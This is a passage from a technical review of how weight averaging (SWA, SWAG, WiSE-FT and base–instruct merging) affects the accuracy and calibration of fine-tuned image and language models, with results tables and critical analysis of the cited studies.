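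The SWA mean here averages $A$ and $B$ separately, which is different from averaging the corrections $BA$. If $A$ and $B$ were single numbers, both equal to 1 at one checkpoint and 3 at another, the average correction would be 5, but the averaged factors would give a correction of 4. This is a simple example of the curvature that makes weight averages differ from logit averages.

The tasks were four sets of multiple-choice questions: OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. (The two ARC sets are school science questions.) Onal and colleagues repeated the training three times and also built ensembles of five ordinary adapters, five SWA models and five SWAG models. For OpenBookQA, the results on familiar data were:

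| Method | Accuracy (%) | Log loss | ECE (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 77.9 | 0.68 | 9.1 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 78.0 | 0.68 | 9.0 | 0.33 |
| SWA | 81.2 | 1.00 | 14.9 | 0.34 |
| Ensemble of five SWA models | 83.3 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 0.26 |
| SWAG | 81.9 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 0.28 |
| Ensemble of five SWAG models | 82.8 | 0.49 | 4.7 | 0.25 |

SWA made the model more accurate but much worse calibrated. Its log loss was also worse than the single adapter's on the other three tasks. SWAG kept the accuracy and cut the ECE to a third of SWA's. On CommonsenseQA, SWAG had a worse ECE than the single adapter (11.0 against 6.4), with a large standard error of 3.2.

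The second log loss of 1.00 in the table is probably a copying error. Averaging probabilities lowers the average log loss unless the members all give the correct answer the same probability, and the fall in the Brier score from 0.34 to 0.26 shows that these members disagreed. ECE is also noisy here, at 30.3 with a standard error of 19.4 for the single adapter on ARC-Challenge. Onal and colleagues rely mainly on log loss and the Brier score.

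The ordinary adapter ensemble hardly differed from a single adapter, which surprised the researchers. By the Brier score identity, its five members can barely have disagreed. The five SWA models disagreed by about 0.08 on the same scale, so ensembling them could lower the Brier score more.

The out-of-distribution tests evaluated the OpenBookQA models on the two ARC sets and two subjects from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The table shows ECE in points.

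| Method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU law | MMLU computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 4.9 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 11.4 |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 4.9 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| SWA | 19.6 | 27.8 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| Ensemble of five SWA models | 10.2 | 16.8 | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| SWAG | 7.4 | 15.5 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Ensemble of five SWAG models | 3.8 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

SWA was 3 to 6 points more accurate than the single adapter on all four sets, but its ECE was two to four times as high. Its log loss ranged from 1.43 to 2.56, which is worse than the 1.39 obtained by assigning 25% to each option of a four-option question.

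On ARC-Easy, the single adapter had an accuracy of 60.2% and an ECE of 4.9, so its mean confidence was at most 65.1%. SWA had an accuracy of 66.5% and, if it was overconfident at every confidence level, a mean confidence of about 86%. On that assumption, SWA raised mean confidence by roughly 20 points and accuracy by about 6.

SWAG reversed much of this damage but still had a higher ECE than the single adapter on every shifted set. Only the ensemble of five SWAG models improved on the single adapter, and it did so on three of the four sets. The accuracy figures support the abstract's claim of greater robustness under distribution shift, but the calibration figures for SWA and SWAG don't, as Onal and colleagues acknowledge in their results.

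They also tested whether a model's uncertainty could tell unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. Ordinary adapter ensembles did this best. On ARC-Easy, the ensembles gave a randomly chosen unfamiliar question higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one 94% of the time, compared with 78% for a single adapter and 72% for SWAG. A method can evidently detect unfamiliar inputs better without having a lower ECE on them.

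### Why the average can be more confident

In the adapter results, SWA and the single adapter differ in their training as well as in averaging, because the SWA checkpoints come from a phase with a constant learning rate. The overconfidence may therefore come from that phase rather than from averaging the weights. The tables don't include the last checkpoint of the phase, which would show how confident the model was before averaging.

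There is some evidence that the training matters more. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, trained each of their networks 30 times from random weights, then ran a further 25 to 100 epochs at a constant learning rate to collect checkpoints. They report ECE for the network before this phase, for SWA and for SWAG, on familiar test data. In points:

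| Task and network | Before averaging | SWA | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller Wide ResNet | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, larger Wide ResNet | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller Wide ResNet | 6.6 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| SST-2, small text model | 3.3 | 8.9 | 3.1 |

On images, SWA barely changed the expected calibration error, while SWAG cut it by at least 70%. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, SWA made calibration much worse. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that this text model, which had no pretraining and little data, was already overfitting and that the extra training steps made this worse. They tuned the learning rate separately for SWA and SWAG, so SWA's averaged weights may differ slightly from the mean of SWAG's distribution.

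Small training sets could explain the adapter results too. SWA improved the probabilities on SNLI and MNLI, which have hundreds of thousands of examples, but ARC-Easy has only 2,251 training questions and ARC-Challenge 1,119. A large model can soon answer nearly all of those correctly, and further training then mostly raises its confidence. If all the checkpoints in the averaging phase are overconfident, their mean will be too.

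*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) documents this drift in newer language models, also fine-tuned with LoRA. During fine-tuning on SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% while its ECE rose from 2.8 to 6.3 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% and its ECE from 2.4 to 3.1 points.

Their remedy is to save an early model and add two penalties to the rest of training. One keeps the predictions close to those of the early model. The other gives less confident targets to borderline examples, identified by their distance from the center of their class in the early model's internal features. To test the method under shift, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy and measured ECE on three other datasets.

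| Method | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.3 | 6.7 | 25.4 |
| Distillation from two teachers | 16.6 | 5.2 | 21.8 |
| Early-model penalties | 9.3 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The comparison covers 12 methods but not SWA, SWAG or an output ensemble, so it can't show whether any of those would have done better. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate the predictions of others, is the closest of these methods to an ensemble, and it helped only a little. The penalties lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about two points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

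When Xie and colleagues replaced the early reference model with a later one for training and testing on ARC-Challenge, the ECE rose from 3.6 to 9.7 and accuracy fell slightly. This suggests that the calibration of a weight average may depend heavily on when the averaging starts. An average that included earlier checkpoints might be less overconfident, though it could also be less accurate. Testing this would require only the checkpoints from an ordinary fine-tuning run.

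### Exploring one solution or combining separate runs

SWAG can improve the calibration of a model from a single training run, but its samples all come from the neighborhood of one solution. Separately trained networks reach different solutions, so their predictions should differ more.

Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, compared averaging predictions within one training run with averaging them across separate runs. They used CIFAR-10, three network designs and ensembles of up to 16 runs. At the end of each run, they trained for a few more epochs at a small constant learning rate, then either kept only the last checkpoint or averaged the predictions of the last ten. These two options gave almost identical Brier scores. Adding separate runs lowered the Brier score every time, for all three designs.

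Ten near-copies of one network make almost the same predictions, so averaging them changes little. Holodnak and Wollaber suggest that a larger learning rate might spread the checkpoints out more, and they don't take the result as proof that local exploration is useless. The 2025 experiments by Jordahn and colleagues support this caution. They tried 21 learning rates for each image network, picked the best on held-out data, and found large gains from SWAG.

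The 2025 study also tests both approaches together, by drawing SWAG samples around each of several separate runs. The table shows ECE in points on CIFAR-100, and every method in it averages probabilities across runs.

| Separate runs | Ordinary networks | SWA networks | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

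SWAG is clearly best with one run but worst with two or more. As runs are added, its ECE keeps rising even though its accuracy improves from 74.4% to 79.4%, because the ensemble becomes underconfident. One SWAG model has a mean confidence of at most 76.4% (its accuracy plus its ECE), and averaging the probabilities of 20 such models can't raise that figure by much. An ensemble with 79.4% accuracy is therefore underconfident by about 3 points or more. Holodnak and Wollaber saw a milder version of this effect on CIFAR-10, where ECE in some cases was lowest with about three runs and then rose.

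Measured by log loss, ordinary ensembles need more runs to overtake SWAG. On CIFAR-100, SWAG has the lower loss with one or two runs (0.960 against 1.022 for one ordinary network), but ordinary ensembles do better from five runs onward. Jordahn and colleagues found the same broad pattern across most of their tasks. On the two CIFAR datasets, shrinking the spread of the SWAG samples improved the combined models' log loss in nearly every case they tried, which is consistent with the samples having softened the predictions too much. The SWA column hardly differs from the column for ordinary networks, so replacing each member with its weight average made little difference to the ensemble's calibration.

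Separate runs are also a better use of memory once there is room for several. SWAG stores the last $K$ differences from the mean for every run, and $K$ was 100 for most of these networks, so a single SWAG model took far more memory than several ordinary ensemble members.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) gives a theoretical account of why separate runs do so well. It shows that an ensemble of separate networks is an exact Bayesian average if the prior (the starting belief about which weights are plausible) is learned from the data. That prior puts all its probability on a few exact settings of the weights. The result answers the complaint that ensembles lack a principled basis, but it doesn't imply that their probabilities are calibrated.

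Under distribution shift, sampling around each run's solution looks more useful. Holodnak and Wollaber describe a 2020 study by Wilson and Izmailov in which SWAG samples around several solutions outperformed both ordinary ensembles and ensembles of SWA networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Jordahn and colleagues tested only whether models could detect unfamiliar data, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Adding local samples slightly improved detection but worsened log loss on familiar data. The adapter results also support local sampling, since the ensemble of five SWAG models had the lowest ECE on three of the four shifted question sets. The extra softening probably offsets some of the overconfidence that comes with shift.

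## Interpolating between pretrained and fine-tuned image models

Model soups and stochastic weight averaging combine networks that have all learned the new task. WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) instead averages a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it started from. These two models differ more than the models in a soup do. The pretrained model is much less accurate on the reference data but often better calibrated under shift, and the average might keep some of that calibration.

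### How WiSE-FT works

The method needs a pretrained model that can already do the task, because otherwise there is no pretrained final layer to average with the fine-tuned one. CLIP meets this condition. Its image encoder $g$ and text encoder give similar outputs for an image and a matching caption. For classification, the text encoder turns one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", into a vector. These vectors are the columns of a matrix $W_0$, and the logits for an image $x$ are $g(x)^\top W_0$. Researchers call this the zero-shot model because it has seen no labelled examples of the task.

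Wortsman and colleagues fine-tune CLIP, initializing the final layer with $W_0$. They then take a weighted average of each parameter in the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, with weight $\alpha$ on the fine-tuned model, and recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the test data.

If fine-tuning changes only the final layer, from $W_0$ to $W_1$, both endpoints share the same encoder, and the averaged model's logits are

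$$g(x)^\top\bigl((1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\bigr) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\, g(x)^\top W_1$$

The right-hand side is a weighted logit ensemble of the two models. When fine-tuning also changes the encoder, $g(x)$ depends on $\alpha$ too and the equality fails.

WiSE-FT became popular for its accuracy. With CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuning all layers raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. The model halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights scored 86.8% and 76.9%, higher than either original model.

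Some of this gain comes from images that both endpoints get wrong. Lin and colleagues found a substantial number of these in every shifted set. In their three-class example, the first class is correct. One endpoint gives logits of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the other gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so each ranks a different wrong class first. Averaging the logits gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which ranks the correct class first. After softmax, each endpoint has a confidence of 0.42 in its wrong answer, and the average has a confidence of 0.36 in the right one. On images like this, averaging raises accuracy and lowers confidence, and both changes improve the calibration of an overconfident model.

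### How confident the two endpoints are

The main text of the WiSE-FT paper does not report ECE. Wortsman and colleagues measured the margin between the largest and second-largest logits, for models with only the final layer fine-tuned. The zero-shot model had larger margins under shift, and the fine-tuned model had larger margins on ImageNet. This pattern helps accuracy, because when the two models disagree, averaging their logits tends to give the prediction of the model with the larger margin. It is little evidence about calibration, because a margin is not a probability and leaves out all but two of the classes.

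Lin and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16 before and after fine-tuning all its layers on ImageNet. The zero-shot model was close to calibrated. The fine-tuned model was highly overconfident, especially under shift. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy was 0.37 and its average confidence was above 0.7. After they fitted a temperature on ImageNet, its confidence matched its accuracy on ImageNet, but its confidence on ImageNet-A was still above 0.6.

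An overconfident endpoint can also make the average less accurate. In Lin and colleagues' two-layer model, multiplying both layers by $\lambda$ multiplies the logits by $\lambda^2$. With logits of 2, 1 and 1, setting $\lambda = \sqrt{5}$ raises confidence from 0.576 to 0.99 without changing the prediction. Suppose this scaled model is averaged with a normal one, and each uses five features that the other doesn't. Once $\lambda^2$ exceeds 5, one feature of the scaled model outweighs all five of the normal model's, so the normal model can only break ties. If each spurious feature has a 90% chance of being replaced at random, the average is more than 3.4 points less accurate than an average of two equally confident models. Lin and colleagues designed BANG to prevent this by making the fine-tuned model less confident before averaging.

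### Calibration of the interpolated model

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports ECE for pretrained CLIP ViT-B/16, the same model after 10 epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet, and the WiSE-FT average of the two. The table shows accuracy in percent and ECE in points for standard fine-tuning of all layers. The last column is the fine-tuned model after temperature scaling.

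| Test set | Accuracy: zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT | ECE: zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT | Fine-tuned, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 5.5 | 14.7 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 5.4 | 11.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 44.0 | 51.9 | 9.7 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 8.5 | 25.4 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
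| ObjectNet | 54.2 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 7.8 | 27.5 | 15.3 | 18.2 |
| Mean of shifted sets | 58.4 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 7.4 | 21.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 |

The table omits the published row for a temperature-scaled zero-shot model because that row is identical to another method's, probably through a copying error.

The WiSE-FT average is more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on every set except ImageNet-R. Its ECE falls between theirs on every set. It is much better calibrated than the fine-tuned model but worse calibrated than the zero-shot model.

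How much of the improvement over the fine-tuned model comes from accuracy and how much from confidence? If both models are overconfident in every bin, ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy, so the fall in ECE splits exactly into a rise in accuracy and a fall in confidence (in points, with small rounding differences):

| Test set | Fall in ECE | From higher accuracy | From lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
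| ImageNet | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 4.2 | 7.1 | −2.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 14.9 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 11.5 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| ObjectNet | 12.3 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Mean of shifted sets | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Under distribution shift, about half of the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) comes from higher accuracy and half from lower confidence, but the split varies a lot between test sets. On ImageNet-V2, nearly all of the improvement comes from lower confidence. On ImageNet-R, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, which suggests that the weight-averaged model was slightly more confident than the fine-tuned model. If the averaged model is underconfident in some bins, its confidence is lower than this calculation from accuracy and ECE implies.

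The averaged model is 4.0 points more accurate than the zero-shot model on the shifted sets. On the same assumption, its mean confidence there is about 74.5%, while the zero-shot model's is at most 65.8% (its accuracy plus its ECE). Interpolation therefore raised confidence at least twice as much as it raised accuracy.

### Other ways of fine-tuning

The fall in confidence depends on the fine-tuning method. Oh and colleagues also applied WiSE-FT to models fine-tuned with three other methods. LP-FT trains a new final layer and then trains all layers. FLYP trains both encoders with the image-caption matching loss that CLIP used in pretraining. CaRot, which Oh and colleagues introduce, adds two terms to that loss. The arrows show the change from the fine-tuned model to its average with the zero-shot model.

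| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy, shifted sets | ECE, shifted sets | ECE, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.5 → 62.4 | 21.9 → 12.1 | 8.8 → 7.1 |
| LP-FT | 59.9 → 61.6 | 14.7 → 14.0 | 5.1 → 5.1 |
| FLYP | 59.4 → 63.4 | 18.4 → 15.3 | 6.4 → 7.7 |
| CaRot | 62.6 → 63.8 | 7.9 → 7.9 | 4.7 → 4.3 |

For the last three methods, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell. If the models are overconfident throughout, interpolation made each of them about one point more confident under shift, so the calibration gain came entirely from higher accuracy. The seeds-only soups show a similar pattern. Confidence fell substantially only with standard fine-tuning, which also produced the most overconfident endpoint.

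In 17 of the 20 combinations of method and shifted set, the averaged model's ECE lies between those of its endpoints. It is lower than both once, by about half a point, for CaRot on ImageNet-R, and higher than both twice, once by only 0.01 points.

CaRot uses a weight average during training. One of its two extra loss terms keeps the image encoder's last matrix close to orthogonal, which keeps the features varied. The other trains the model to match the predictions of a teacher, which is an exponential moving average of the model's own weights. Adding only the teacher term to the FLYP loss cut ECE on the shifted sets from 18.4 to 7.7 points and raised accuracy from 59.4% to 62.3%. This improved calibration more than any interpolation in the table did. The teacher's soft predictions discourage extreme confidence, as label smoothing does, but by an amount that varies with the image. CaRot's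 ECE under shift was still slightly above the zero-shot model's 7.4.

Temperature scaling is a useful comparison for WiSE-FT because it also fits one number by ECE on ImageNet. For standard fine-tuning, it brought ECE under shift to 12.6, almost the same as WiSE-FT's 12.1, by lowering confidence about 9 points without changing accuracy. Its ECE was lower than WiSE-FT's on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R and higher on the other three sets. For LP-FT, its ECE under shift was clearly lower, at 9.8 against 14.0. Someone who cares only about ECE therefore has little reason to prefer WiSE-FT to temperature scaling, but WiSE-FT also makes the model more accurate.

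### Choosing α on the reference data

For each fine-tuning method, Oh and colleagues chose the $\alpha$ with the lowest ECE on ImageNet. Their search can't have included the endpoints if it used the images in the tables. The zero-shot model's ImageNet ECE of 5.7 is lower than the 7.1 of the average selected for standard fine-tuning, and FLYP's average, at 7.7, has a higher ECE than both of its endpoints.

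This rule favors values of $\alpha$ near whichever endpoint is better calibrated on ImageNet. For standard fine-tuning, that is the zero-shot model, which is also better calibrated under shift. For LP-FT, it is the fine-tuned model (ECE 5.1 against 5.7), whose ECE under shift is twice the zero-shot model's. The rule may have chosen an $\alpha$ close to 1 for LP-FT, which would explain why interpolation changed so little. The tables show only one point on each path, chosen without using shifted data, so they don't show the lowest ECE that interpolation can reach under shift, or what happens at the usual $\alpha = 0.5$.

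Oh and colleagues have a theoretical reason to rely on the reference data. For two-class problems, they prove an upper bound on a measure of calibration error under shift:

$$\text{error under shift} \;\le\; \text{error on reference data} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \text{other terms}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix, after scaling each feature to variance 1. They say the bound seems "quite loose" but point to their experiments as support. The bound is in fact too loose to constrain anything. With that scaling, the singular values average 1, so the smallest is at most 1 and $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$. The error on the left is a mean squared difference between two numbers from 0 to 1, so it can never exceed 1.

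The measurements are also a reason not to rely on reference ECE. The zero-shot and LP-FT models have nearly the same ECE on ImageNet, but under shift their ECEs are 7.4 and 14.7, respectively. This agrees with Abe and colleagues, who found that a model's reference ECE was a poor predictor of its ECE under shift.

The best $\alpha$ for accuracy also changes under distribution shift. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, found that an ensemble of a zero-shot and a fine-tuned CLIP was most accurate on ImageNet at $\alpha = 0.5$ and on the shifted sets at $\alpha = 0.3$. They therefore set $\alpha$ separately for each image, and favor the fine-tuned model more when the image resembles training images that the fine-tuned model got right and the zero-shot model got wrong. This raised accuracy under shift by 1.5 to 2 points over an ordinary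 output ensemble, with almost no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. The method requires running both models, because averaging their weights fixes one $\alpha$ for all images.

### Averaging weights or outputs of the same pair

Zhu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of average on the same endpoints. Their output ensemble averages probabilities, and they chose $\alpha$ for each method by accuracy on held-out ImageNet data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

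| Fine-tuned model | ImageNet: weights | ImageNet: outputs | Shifted sets: weights | Shifted sets: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, all layers | 77.9 | 77.3 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| ViT-B/32, LP-FT | 78.0 | 77.8 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| ViT-B/16, all layers | 82.5 | 82.2 | 60.6 | 60.2 |
| ViT-B/16, LP-FT | 82.4 | 82.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 |

Averaging weights does better than averaging outputs in every column, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. But among the shifted sets that were averaged together, ImageNet-R is an exception: averaging outputs was better there in all four cases, by up to 2 points.

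Lin and colleagues likewise found weight averaging more accurate on the ImageNet shifts, but no better on four unrelated tasks, including recognizing cars and food. They attribute this to weight averaging's extra emphasis on shared features. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet probably learns little useful for telling cars apart, so it shares few reliable features with the zero-shot model on that task.

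These comparisons cover accuracy, and the ECE tables from Oh and colleagues don't include an output ensemble. An expansion that Lin and colleagues derive for a two-layer network gives some idea of how confidence should differ. If fine-tuning changes both layers slightly, the fine-tuned logits are approximately

$$z_1 \approx z_0 + L + B$$

where $z_0$ are the pretrained logits, $L$ contains the effects of changing each layer alone, and $B$ is the extra effect of changing both together. Lin and colleagues use the expansion for two fine-tuned models. For WiSE-FT, one endpoint has no changes at all, and the result is simpler. Multiplying both changes by $\alpha$ multiplies $L$ by $\alpha$ and $B$ by $\alpha^2$, so

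$$z_{\text{ensemble}} \approx z_0 + \alpha L + \alpha B, \qquad z_{\text{WiSE-FT}} \approx z_0 + \alpha L + \alpha^2 B$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the logit ensemble keeps half of the joint effect and WiSE-FT keeps a quarter. Suppose, in a two-class problem, that fine-tuning raises a margin from 1 to 5, with $L$ and $B$ contributing 2 each. The logit ensemble then has a margin of 3 and a confidence of 0.953, while WiSE-FT has a margin of 2.5 and a confidence of 0.924. Averaging the two models' probabilities gives a confidence of 0.862. So if the joint effect contributes to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence, WiSE-FT should be less confident than a logit ensemble, though in this example it is still more confident than a probability ensemble. The exact fractions won't hold in deeper networks.

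The tables from Oh and colleagues do give an upper limit on the probability ensemble's mean confidence, which can't exceed the weighted average of its members' mean confidences. On ImageNet, the zero-shot model's mean confidence is at most 74.0% and the fine-tuned model's at most 90.4%, so an equal mixture's is at most 82.2%. Zhu and colleagues' ViT-B/16 output ensemble was 82.2% accurate on ImageNet. If a similar accuracy holds for this pair, the equal mixture would be underconfident on ImageNet, because its members disagree often enough to push its confidence below the limit. Under shift, the limit is 72.6%, well above an accuracy of about 60%, so the lower confidence would probably improve calibration there.

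## Interpolating between base and instruction-tuned language models

Developers of open language models often release both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruct model. The instruct model starts from the base model's weights and is post-trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. WiSE-FT can be applied to this pair, with the base model at α = 0 and the instruct model at α = 1, and averaging the weights requires no further training.

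Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested whether this average repairs the damage that post-training does to calibration. They merged pairs from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, at steps of 0.1 in α. They measured accuracy and ECE on three benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, with ten-option questions from 14 subjects
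- GPQA, with graduate-level science questions that non-experts struggle to answer even with web access
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), with 23 reasoning tasks on which earlier models did worse than the average human rater

### Spherical and linear interpolation

Most of their results use spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc between the two weight vectors instead of a straight line. If $\Omega$ is the angle between the vectors, the merged weights are

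$$\theta(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_0 + \frac{\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1$$

For small angles, $\sin x \approx x$, so the spherical coefficients are close to the linear ones, $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. If the vectors were 10 degrees apart, both coefficients at the midpoint would be 0.502 instead of 0.5. At α = 0.5, Gemma-3-12B had an MMLU-Pro ECE of 26.5 points with spherical interpolation and 26.6 with linear, so it is reasonable to treat these spherical merges as ordinary weight averages. DARE-TIES, a more elaborate method that drops some of the changes made by post-training and scales up the rest, gave 28.2.

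### How much calibration the midpoint recovers

The table shows accuracy in percent and ECE in points on MMLU-Pro, for the base model, the spherical midpoint and the instruct model.

| Model | Accuracy: base | Midpoint | Instruct | ECE: base | Midpoint | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 30.6 | 29.8 | 2 | 27 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 44.1 | 39.8 | 2 | 27 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 51.9 | 47.8 | 4 | 22 | 48 |
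| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 29.0 | 28.1 | 6 | 11 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 36.4 | 32.8 | 4 | 12 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 6 | 15 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 | 36.5 | 37.7 | 6 | 5 | 19 |

Post-training made every model much worse calibrated but had little effect on accuracy, except for Llama's. The midpoint had at most half the instruct model's ECE in all seven pairs, and in six it was more accurate than both endpoints. But outside the Llama pair, its ECE was still two to eleven times the base model's.

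Merged models usually Pareto-dominate only their instruct parent, although Hu and colleagues conclude that they "Pareto-dominate their parents". One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and calibration and better on one. A few merges beat both parents on both measures, but by very little. One DARE-TIES merge of Llama-3.1-8B (α = 0.8) scored 37.9% on MMLU-Pro with an ECE of 5.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the base model.

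They also report that merging helps more as models get larger. Within the Gemma family, the best merges for the 12B and 27B models scored over 4 points higher on MMLU-Pro than their instruct parents, and smaller models gained less. The Qwen results don't fit this pattern well, since the 3B model gained 5 points and the 7B model gained under 3.

### The path for Gemma-3-12B

Hu and colleagues don't report mean confidence on MMLU-Pro, but adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimate if the models are overconfident in every bin. The base model's ECE is only 2.4 points, so its mean confidence must be between 40% and 45% even if that assumption is wrong.

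| α | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Estimated mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.35 | 2.4 | 40–45 |
| 0.1 | 43.19 | 7.9 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 44.11 | 17.3 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 44.07 | 26.5 | 71 |
| 0.7 | 43.22 | 35.2 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 41.43 | 43.0 | 84 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.82 | 53.3 | 93 |

The method can be checked on GPQA, where Hu and colleagues plot mean confidence and describe a rise from about 40% for base models to over 90% for instruct models. For Gemma-3-12B, accuracy plus ECE on GPQA is 39% for the base model and 93% for the instruct model.

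The midpoint model's ECE is 26.5 points, about half the instruct model's 53.3 but eleven times the base model's 2.4. By the estimate above, the merged model is about 71% confident in answers that are right 44% of the time.

Moving from the instruct model to the midpoint lowered ECE by 26.8 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy and, by the same estimate, 22.5 from lower confidence. The split under distribution shift was about even for the CLIP models that Oh and colleagues fine-tuned in the standard way. Language models gain more from lower confidence, presumably because the instruct endpoint is so overconfident.

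The midpoint may not be the best compromise on this benchmark. Between α = 0.2 and α = 0.6, accuracy stays within half a point while ECE rises steadily. At α = 0.2, the merged model scored 43.9% with an ECE of 12.5 points, less than half of the midpoint's. The reason to move further toward the instruct model is to improve behavior that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

### The step between α = 0.9 and α = 1

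Merging appears much more successful for Llama-3.1-8B. On GPQA, the spherical merge at α = 0.7 had an ECE of 6.5 points, compared with 32.0 for the instruct model and 5.8 for the base model. The merge was also the most accurate of the three, at 33.0% compared with 29.1% and 31.5%, respectively.

Almost all of that improvement happens right next to the instruct model. At α = 0.9, ECE had already fallen to 8.0. A similar step appears in the other families. The table shows how much ECE rose, in points, over the last two steps toward the instruct model.

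| Model and benchmark | From α = 0.8 to 0.9 | From α = 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, GPQA | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B, MMLU-Pro | 2.9 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 0.9 | 24.0 |

Hu and colleagues don't comment on the step. A network's outputs change continuously with its weights and can change steeply, but it is odd that the steep part falls in the same place for three unrelated families, and odder that the curve then flattens. When Hu and colleagues extrapolated Gemma-3-12B past the instruct model, its MMLU-Pro ECE at α = 1.1 was only 1.5 points higher than at α = 1.

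Testing the released instruct models and the merged ones under different conditions could produce such a step. Another result hints that conditions were uneven. At α = 0.6, the spherical and linear merges of Qwen2.5-7B should have almost the same weights, and their MMLU-Pro accuracy (45.5% and 45.6%) and ECE (17.1 and 16.9 points) are almost the same. Yet they scored 53.4% and 32.7% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a required length.

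One candidate explanation for the step is the chat template, the fixed markup that wraps a user's message to mark it as part of a conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1% on average over six pairs of models, and the chat template added another 2.74%. These are probably percentage points, since they add up to the combined increase of 15.8%. If that average applied here, the template would account for only a small part of the step. Testing the instruct weights and a merge at α = 0.9 with identical prompts and software would show whether the step comes from the weights or from differences in the test setup.

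The answer affects how much of the recovery can be attributed to averaging. The last step accounts for 10.3 of the 26.8 points recovered at the midpoint for Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, and for 24.0 of the 25.5 points recovered at α = 0.7 for Llama on GPQA.

The Llama result has a further weakness. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and all the Llama models scored between 29% and 33%. The merged model's low ECE may only mean that it spreads its probability almost evenly over the options. Hu and colleagues report no Brier score or log loss to check this.

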